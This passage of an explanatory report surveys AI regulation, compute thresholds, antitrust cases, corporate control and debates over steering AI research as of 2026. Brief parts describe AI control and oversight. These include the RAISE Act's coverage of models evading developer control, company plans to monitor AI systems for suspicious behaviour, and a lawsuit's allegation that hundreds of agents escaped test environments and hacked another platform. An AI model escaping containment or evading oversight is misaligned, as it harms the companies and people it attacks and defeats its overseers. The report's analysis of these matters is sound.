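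| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for makers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 |
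| President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | Repealed in January 2025 |

The EU changed its timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The law also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### AGI as a contract term

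A contract addressed AI's competition with humans before any law did. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The clause would have kept a commercial partner from controlling the most powerful systems. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute that decision.

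Over the next several years, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the comparison with humans in their agreement with terms that were easier to apply. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieved.

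When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the statement no longer affected those payments. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies evidently found a date easier to work with than the standard in OpenAI's mission, which was outperforming people "at most economically valuable work".

Some laws use human ability to define danger. New York's definition includes the risk that a model will give "expert-level" help with a biological or nuclear weapon. The EU can also consider benchmark results when it decides whether a model poses a risk to society as a whole. None of these laws forbids developers from building machines that surpass people.

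### The replacement of workers

American and European law mostly regulates how employers replace workers, not whether they may do so. A 1988 federal law usually requires American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the reason. Since 2025, New York's form for these notices has included a question about whether automation contributed to the layoff.

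The EU AI Act treats software that selects, monitors, promotes or dismisses workers as high-risk, and requires employers to tell workers before using it. Software that does the workers' jobs is not high-risk for that reason alone. A program that ranks a call centre's staff would therefore face more rules than one that answers all the calls. The EU has postponed some of the Act's duties, including those for the ranking program.

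China is a partial exception. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators held that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee just because it had decided to use AI for his work. Some American unions have won similar protection through contracts. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, and dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts won limits on fully automated port machinery in 2025. Both groups had gone on strike, which fits Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that workers have bargaining power while employers still need them. Young people who have not yet found a job have no such contract.

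### Autonomy and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An introductory note explains this as some independence from human involvement. Even a chatbot that waits for every question meets this requirement, because it composes its answers by itself.

The Act treats higher levels of autonomy as a reason for more supervision. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run, and the oversight must match the risks, the level of autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

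- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much
- interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse it if necessary
- stop the system safely

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

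Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date is 2 August 2028. EU legislators wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

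The delay may improve the standards, but the more basic problem with Article 14 is that requiring a person to have the power to overrule a machine doesn't ensure that they will know when to use it, as the experiment on fake hotel reviews showed. Article 14 is more promising where a person has time and independent evidence, as a radiologist does, than where someone approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day.

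New York's law covers autonomy only when it could lead to a catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These include risks from a model that carries out a cyberattack or an act such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or that evades the control of its developer or user.

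Developers must report critical safety incidents to New York State within 72 hours, including any loss of control that causes death or injury. An agent that escaped a test environment without hurting anyone would not fall into that category, though another part of the definition might cover it. Even if the escape were reported, the public might not find out, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

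### Company thresholds for automated research

The most specific rules about autonomy come from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that defines levels of ability at which the company will take more precautions. Each framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Framework | Threshold based on human work | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
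|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | One year brings as much progress as two years would have brought |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Progress becomes substantially faster than it was historically |

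These thresholds are based on comparisons with people, and they define the ability to replace people as a danger. The danger OpenAI describes is close to its own goal of an automated AI researcher.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic came to announce on 10 November that it had met its threshold. Anthropic used the second test, which requires the pace of progress to double. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If programmers wrote code twice as fast but still had to wait for the same experiments on the same chips, progress would speed up by much less. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

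The policy let Anthropic rely on expected instead of observed progress. This makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them may act too late. In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not name the future models it had in mind or explain how much acceleration it expected from them. METR calculated from Anthropic's private August report that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

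Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to strengthen security, test its models' aims more systematically and publish reports for outside review. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. On that reading, meeting the threshold would also be progress on the company's business plan.

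State law gives such frameworks some force. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. But the companies decide what goes into the framework and can change it if they publish the new version with their reasons. New York will also require a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Publicity and the risk of losing customers are probably stronger deterrents than the fines.

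New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Why regulators count compute

To decide which models these laws cover, legislators needed something they could measure before a model caused any harm. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for using compute:

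- Regulators can detect it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.
- Suppliers can withhold it. A chip is a physical object that only one customer can have at a time, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost without cost.
- Anyone with access to the records can count it. Arithmetic operations are easier to report and verify than intelligence or danger.
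- Few firms supply it. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits.

These properties let governments use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the resources, and enforce rules. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect, but the paper acknowledges the risks, including threats to privacy and the centralisation of power. It advises governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

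The fourth property means that concentrated compute is easier to regulate. A government can supervise five large developers more easily than 5,000 small ones, and can block exports more easily when there is only one important manufacturer. A government that regulates through compute therefore has some reason to tolerate the concentration that Siddarth and colleagues criticised. But regulators would not need to create that concentration, because it existed before the thresholds.

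| Law | Training compute | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish information about the model and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish information about the model and report incidents |

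In both states, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and in New York they must register. The repealed Biden order also used 10^26 as a threshold for reporting to the federal government.

### A worked example

A common rule estimates the compute needed to train a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *C* is the number of operations, and *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

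For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is 63% of the EU's threshold. The developer could train on almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing it. The example closely matches Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
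| The example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public | Not public | About 9.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and only those count in the calculation. It was among the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, yet by this estimate it used only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold.

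### What the threshold misses

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute earlier language models needed for a given ability every eight months. If that rate has held, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when the EU AI Act became law in August 2024 could be matched in December 2026 with about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the Act's 10^25 threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown several times over in that period, so the fixed threshold catches more models that are no longer exceptional.

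Sastry and colleagues also warn about narrow models that need little compute but could do serious harm. The Biden order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. None of the three laws in the table has an automatic threshold of that kind.

Training compute also does not measure what people let a model do. A company can connect a small model to a bank account or run thousands of copies as agents without changing the model's training compute. The thresholds therefore identify developers with large budgets better than they identify dangerous systems. This is still useful, because those developers are usually the first to build models with new abilities and can afford to test for them.

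The European Commission can address some of these gaps by changing the compute threshold or by designating a model that falls below it. Before designating a model, it considers other evidence, including benchmark results, the number of users, the tools the model can use and its "level of autonomy". A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose the relevant risks. New York and California cannot designate individual models below their threshold.

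### Export controls

The United States uses compute more forcefully against foreign rivals than against its own developers. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its main measure applies to the chip instead of the model:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400.

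US export controls have changed repeatedly. A rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and required licenses to export the parameters of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce that rule. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously refused by default.

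Export controls show that a government can withhold compute, as Sastry and colleagues argued. But they are a tool of rivalry between states and don't limit how much compute an American company may hold. They may also concentrate compute in fewer countries, although China's small share of the largest data centres is partly due to the limits of its own chip industry.

### Antitrust inquiries

Competition authorities deal with concentration more directly and are examining several parts of the industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes US and European investigations into the risk of monopolies. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers (FTC, 2025). The staff found that such deals could affect other firms' access to computing power and engineers,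 make it costly for the developer to change provider, and give the provider sensitive information about the developer's technology.

Nvidia has attracted the most attention. The US Justice Department has been investigating its practices for years and is also reviewing its purchase of Hugging Face (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models. The department wants to know whether the $12.9 billion deal would give Nvidia control over an important way of distributing AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Open-weight models have been the clearest exception to concentration, so the website's ownership also matters to people who don't buy chips.

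The Justice Department is also investigating whether Nvidia arranged another deal to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed the chip company Groq's technology and hired its founder instead of buying the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). France's competition authority had almost finished its long investigation of Nvidia in July, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

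Antitrust law can only partly address concentrated compute. In the United States, a company may lawfully hold a dominant position that it won by making a better product. If returns to scale are the main cause of the concentration, regulators can stop companies from adding to their advantage through acquisitions or unfair contracts, but they can't make a large training run cheap.

### Two lawsuits with opposite aims

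On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies on behalf of other subscribers. They argued that an agreement to slow progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

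The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. But *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the staff were right, the only kind of slowdown the plaintiffs consider lawful is also the least likely to happen.

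The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, and executives can praise the same essay on the same day without having made one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Sam Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown could protect the current leaders. But antitrust law can discourage companies from agreeing on precautions that none of them would take alone.

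In the second lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, four non-profit organisations ask a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on warnings of catastrophe from the companies' own executives and on incidents in which agents acted without human direction. In July, for example, hundreds of agents allegedly escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice.

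Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta over practices they call unlawful, which include developing AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The case comes closer than any other legal action to challenging the aims of AI research. No court had ruled on it by 13 November.

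The suit will be hard to win. California's Unfair Competition Law broadly covers unlawful and unfair business practices, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by spending its own resources to counter the practice. Even so, a judge may hesitate to stop a national industry under a state consumer law when Congress has chosen not to regulate it.

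### Public computing programmes

Governments can also reduce concentration by supplying compute themselves. New York is a partner in Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project that gives researchers in the state access to computing power. According to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a new state research centre will use Empire AI to evaluate advanced AI systems. The RAISE Act exempts Empire AI and accredited New York universities. California's SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but does not fund its construction.

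These programmes are small compared with what the companies spend. Empire AI's whole budget equals about five days of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, or roughly 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI used in December 2025. The EU has announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. All five together would have less than a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

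Public compute can't yet produce a leading publicly owned model, but it can still greatly help research that doesn't require the largest models. For example, a university needs far less compute to test a company's model for hidden faults than the company used to train it.

### Who controls Anthropic

Decisions can be concentrated even when a company sells its shares to the public, as in Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

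| Who holds the shares | What they control |
|---|---|
| The seven founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | The election of a majority of the board |
| Public shareholders and other Class A holders | 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through Class N shares | No votes, except where the law requires them |

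If every public shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. They keep this power even if they give away almost all their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the public vote. The founders lose this voting power if the company that holds it has fewer than three of them left for 90 days.

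Unequal voting rights are common in technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. The trust is unusual because its trustees are supposed to put the company's mission before profit. It can protect a costly safety decision from impatient investors, which an ordinary company might struggle to do.

The trust is less independent than its power over the board suggests. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it, and considers it a good corporate governance body that lacks expertise in AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders can't see exactly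 how anyone could dissolve it.

Shareholders can also have influence without votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they have leverage as suppliers of its computing capacity. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of compute in total.

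## Should governments try to change the direction of AI research?

Most of the rules, contracts and lawsuits of 2026 are meant to limit the damage from AI without changing the direction that AI companies have chosen. Some critics want to change that direction. American politicians took little interest in shaping AI's effects on work until 2026, when public anxiety and an election led to many proposals at once. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) called them "a soup, not a plan".

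### Complementarity, participation and mutualism

Siddarth and colleagues would replace competition with humans, autonomy and centralisation with three other principles.

| Principle | What it means | Measures they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Technology works with people and institutions instead of replacing them | Reject automating human labour as a goal, and study what each new technology did to jobs |
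| Participation | The people affected help to set the goals | Pay people for data and labour, and give communities a say over models built from their data |
| Mutualism | Many different approaches build on one another | Measure and report how a technology shifts economic and political power |

Their main example is Taiwan, where volunteer programmers and the digital minister, Audrey Tang, built online platforms for debating policy. They report that more than half of the country's 24 million people have taken part. They also cite Wikipedia and eBird, a project that has collected over a billion bird records from volunteers.

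Siddarth and colleagues admit that they can't measure the combined value of these projects, because existing research programmes aren't designed to measure that kind of value. Funders therefore have little basis for choosing between these projects and conventional AI research. But the projects cost little by comparison, so a government could support more of them without stopping anyone from pursuing AGI.

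The paper calls naming one correct path "self-defeating", because that would centralise decisions again, and it doesn't propose that governments choose the new direction. Leaving the direction open makes the proposal hard to turn into policy. But the worry is reasonable, since an official who decides what researchers may aim for holds much the same power that the paper criticises.

### Dropping AGI as the shared goal

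Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, address researchers rather than governments. Two of the 16 authors, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, had also argued against fully autonomous agents. The paper describes six problems that it thinks AGI makes worse:

- Researchers use the same word for different goals and believe they agree.
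- Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Political and moral choices look like technical ones.
- Luck and financial incentives decide which goals spread.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- Other disciplines, affected communities and researchers without much compute have little say.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft illustrates the first problem, since the two companies had to define AGI by profit before they could use the term. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) suggests a deeper reason for the disagreement. Some researchers think intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Others think it is many abilities, each suited to a setting. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking distance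 and direction, which works on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. AGI is a natural goal under the first view, but makes little sense under the second, which would not place the ant and a person on one scale.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI research pursue specific goals, pursue several at once, and let more kinds of people choose them. They would also spread computing resources more evenly among approaches. The recommendation to pursue several goals matters most. Specific goals alone would change little, because OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher is already fairly specific. If the field insists on one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but that is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI could say it already has that goal.

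Other researchers would keep AGI as a goal but define it better, for example with levels like those for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this might solve some of the problems, but argue that people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the term attracts hype however carefully people define it. The complaint about hype has weakened since 2025, as general-purpose models have taken on much longer tasks, but whether one goal should dominate the field remains a separate question.

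### Acemoglu's policy levers

Daron Acemoglu has worked out the most detailed programme for governments. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue that new technology has "no singular, inevitable path". In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

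Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives instructions so simple that anybody with a screwdriver can follow them. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and completes the paperwork. The same language model could run both tools, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker AI is a way of using technology, not a separate kind of technology.

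Their best argument that markets will choose badly concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on their knowledge. Suppose a firm makes $100, pays such workers $70 and keeps $30. If it automates, it makes $95 after paying for the machines, but it needs to pay workers only $55. The owners gain $10 and the workers lose $15, so the firm has a reason to automate even though total income falls by $5.

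Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy. The main ones are:

- Taxes: make the tax on hiring and training people equal to the tax on buying equipment and software.
- Public purchasing: use the government's share of health and education spending to favour tools that support staff. American public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023.
- Research funding: pay for research on how people and AI can work together, partly through prizes like DARPA's.
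- Competition and labour law: examine mergers more strictly, give workers a voice in how employers use AI, and protect their expertise from unpaid use as training data.

The tax change is the easiest to defend, because it removes an existing bias and doesn't require predicting what a technology will do. Research funding gives the government much less influence than it once had. Federal spending on AI research was close to $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is "enough money to move the needle". That may be true for a neglected subject such as teamwork between people and AI, but it is unlikely for the whole field, since Anthropic alone spent about three times that annual amount on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

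They also blame an ideology in computer science that treats AGI as the highest goal, but say that as economists they have little to offer on how to change it. In their paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues try to change it from inside the field.

### The case against steering

The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the reply to Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap*, argues in *WTF is pro worker AI* that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads an ability can lower the pay of those who already had it, as digital maps did for taxi drivers. Universal education likewise made reading less of an advantage, but few people would call that bad for workers.

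Acemoglu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calling a technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new tasks for people. But Gans notes that even their own example, an AI aid for teachers, might let more people teach well and so increase competition for teaching jobs. He wants economists to start by identifying what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. The firm that automates at a loss to society is an example of such a failure, but it is a much better argument for changing taxes or bargaining than for a list of approved technologies.

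A technology's effects on jobs are also hard to predict. Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers* argues that economists could hardly isolate one technology's effect even in hindsight, and that someone in 1870 could not have forecast it. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that millions of business decisions shape the outcome. EIG's *AI* acknowledges that the American government was pivotal to the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but says that officials awarding research grants don't ask how a technology will affect demand for labour.

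Governments have changed the direction of technology where the aim was easy to measure. Subsidies for solar power helped cut the cost of solar electricity by almost 90% between 2009 and 2019. To decide what to subsidize, officials only had to know that solar panels burn no fuel. There is no similar test for whether a program will help workers, and a general-purpose model can help one group of workers while replacing another.

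Competition between states is a bigger problem for some proposals than for others. If the United States told its laboratories to stop pursuing AGI, Chinese laboratories could continue, and American firms might then use their open-weight models. Siddarth and colleagues answer that a race to build this kind of AI leads both countries towards centralised control, so winning would defeat the purpose. That is a reason to want the race to end, but it doesn't protect a country that leaves first from rivals that continue. Taxing labour and machines equally carries much less of this risk, because it doesn't prevent a laboratory from building anything.

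### What past steering achieved

| Programme | What officials wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA under Licklider, from 1962 | Computers that many people could use interactively | Time-sharing spread, and ARPA later built the forerunner of the internet |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992 | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Researchers built the machines, but industry did not adopt them |
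| DARPA's Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993 | An autonomous vehicle and two military assistants | It produced useful components, and only the navy's assistant did well in use |
| DARPA's speech contests, from 1987 | Measurable progress in transcribing speech | Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules |
| US law on electronic health records, 2009 | Electronic records in hospitals | Adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all within a decade |

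Officials did better when they set a problem and could see whether anyone had solved it than when they specified a complete machine years ahead. Even the successes had unplanned effects. For example, DARPA's contests helped establish the habit of judging research by scores, which later gave an advantage to whoever had the most compute.

Acemoglu and colleagues offer the health records law as a precedent. It shows that a government can get a technology into almost every hospital, but not that it can make the technology help staff. In a 2016 study, Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed American doctors spending nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Some of that paperwork would have existed anyway, but the law did not control how the technology changed people's work, as a pro-worker policy must.

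The older cases also come from a time when governments had more influence. ARPA could shape computing in the 1960s because few others were paying for such research. Today it would have to outbid some of the world's richest companies for researchers.

### A few developers or many?

Changing who develops AI might matter as much as changing what they aim for. A few developers are easier to inspect than many, and can more easily agree on precautions. In the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model of a race to build AI, and found that adding teams can make disaster more likely because each team has more reason to neglect safety.

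Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 10% with five developers (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 64% with 50. If a single accident anywhere could be catastrophic, having five developers is much safer. But if the damage is proportional to the number of people who rely on the developer, and all developers have equal shares of users, the expected damage is the same, though with 50 developers it comes from smaller, more frequent accidents. Neither calculation includes deliberate abuse of power, which is the main reason to fear a small group.

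A small group can also capture its regulators, so that the rules serve the companies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, studied the same trade-off in international rule-making bodies. A central body gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure, but many separate bodies also favour the powerful, who can afford to send people to every meeting. Central bodies have more authority and avoid contradictory policies, such as the ozone treaty's promotion of substitute gases that turned out to warm the climate. However, they are slow. Nineteen countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, while talks among 125 parties that began in 1986 took 91 months.

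Much of what Cihon and colleagues wrote about regulation also applies to joint development. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the most ambitious proposal for joint development, under which one multinational consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI.

| | Single international project | Public compute | Wide release of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
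| Who gains power | Member governments and the project's managers | Researchers, and the agencies that allocate machines | Anyone able to run or modify a model |
| Inspection | Easy for members, perhaps impossible for others | Outsiders can test models if companies give them access | Anyone can study the parameters |
| Coordination on safety | Easiest, with one set of rules | Little direct effect | Hardest, because users can remove safeguards |
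| Risk of capture | Highest stakes, because everything depends on one body | Established universities may get most of the machines | Lower for users, but developers can stop publishing |
| Main obstacle | Rival states must pool their best work | Budgets are far below those of companies | Training still depends on a few companies |

CERN and ITER are two precedents from physics for an international AI project. CERN, the European laboratory, has worked well since 1954, but no company was racing to build a better particle accelerator. ITER, a fusion reactor, has China, Russia and the United States among its members, which shows that rivals can cooperate. Its members signed the agreement in 2006, hoping to start the reactor in about ten years, and now expect research to begin in 2034. An AI project that slow would work only if its members could stop everyone else in the meantime. Cihon and colleagues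 also warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having none.

Open models spread the use of AI the most but do the least to control it. Public compute changes the least, and the companies that train the most powerful models will still make the decisions about them. But it is the safest choice under uncertainty, because independent testing is useful whether there are five developers or 50.

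### Institutional reform and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on what laboratories build and more on how society adapts. They classify views of AI by whether each takes seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether it takes seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many AI executives accept the potential and ignore the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Other people know the obstacles well but want to keep professions and rules as they are.

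Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make testing faster without making it unsafe. Acemoglu and colleagues take a similar view of licensing and would let nurses with good tools do some of the work now reserved for doctors.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they're right, society can't rely on keeping the models from dangerous people or on training every model to behave well. It needs resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is less vulnerable to a cyberattack, whoever launches it and whichever model they use.

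This position avoids two of the main objections to steering. It doesn't require officials to predict which research will help workers, and a country can become more resilient even if its rivals don't. But the essay announces a new research organisation, so it presents an agenda and doesn't yet show that the reforms work. The reforms would also leave most of the leading developers' power in place.

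Timing is another difficulty, because institutions could face AI's harms well before they receive its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor developed earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. That seems right for drugs and hospital software, which need trials, training and approval. It is less reassuring about crime, because an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval.

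### Does history show that another path was available?

Critics of AI's direction rely heavily on history. Siddarth and colleagues say the record of personal computers and the internet shows that "a better alternative is possible". Acemoglu told Axios that there were other visions, in which AI would complement people, but that the AI community "never got on board with them" (*Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, 2026).

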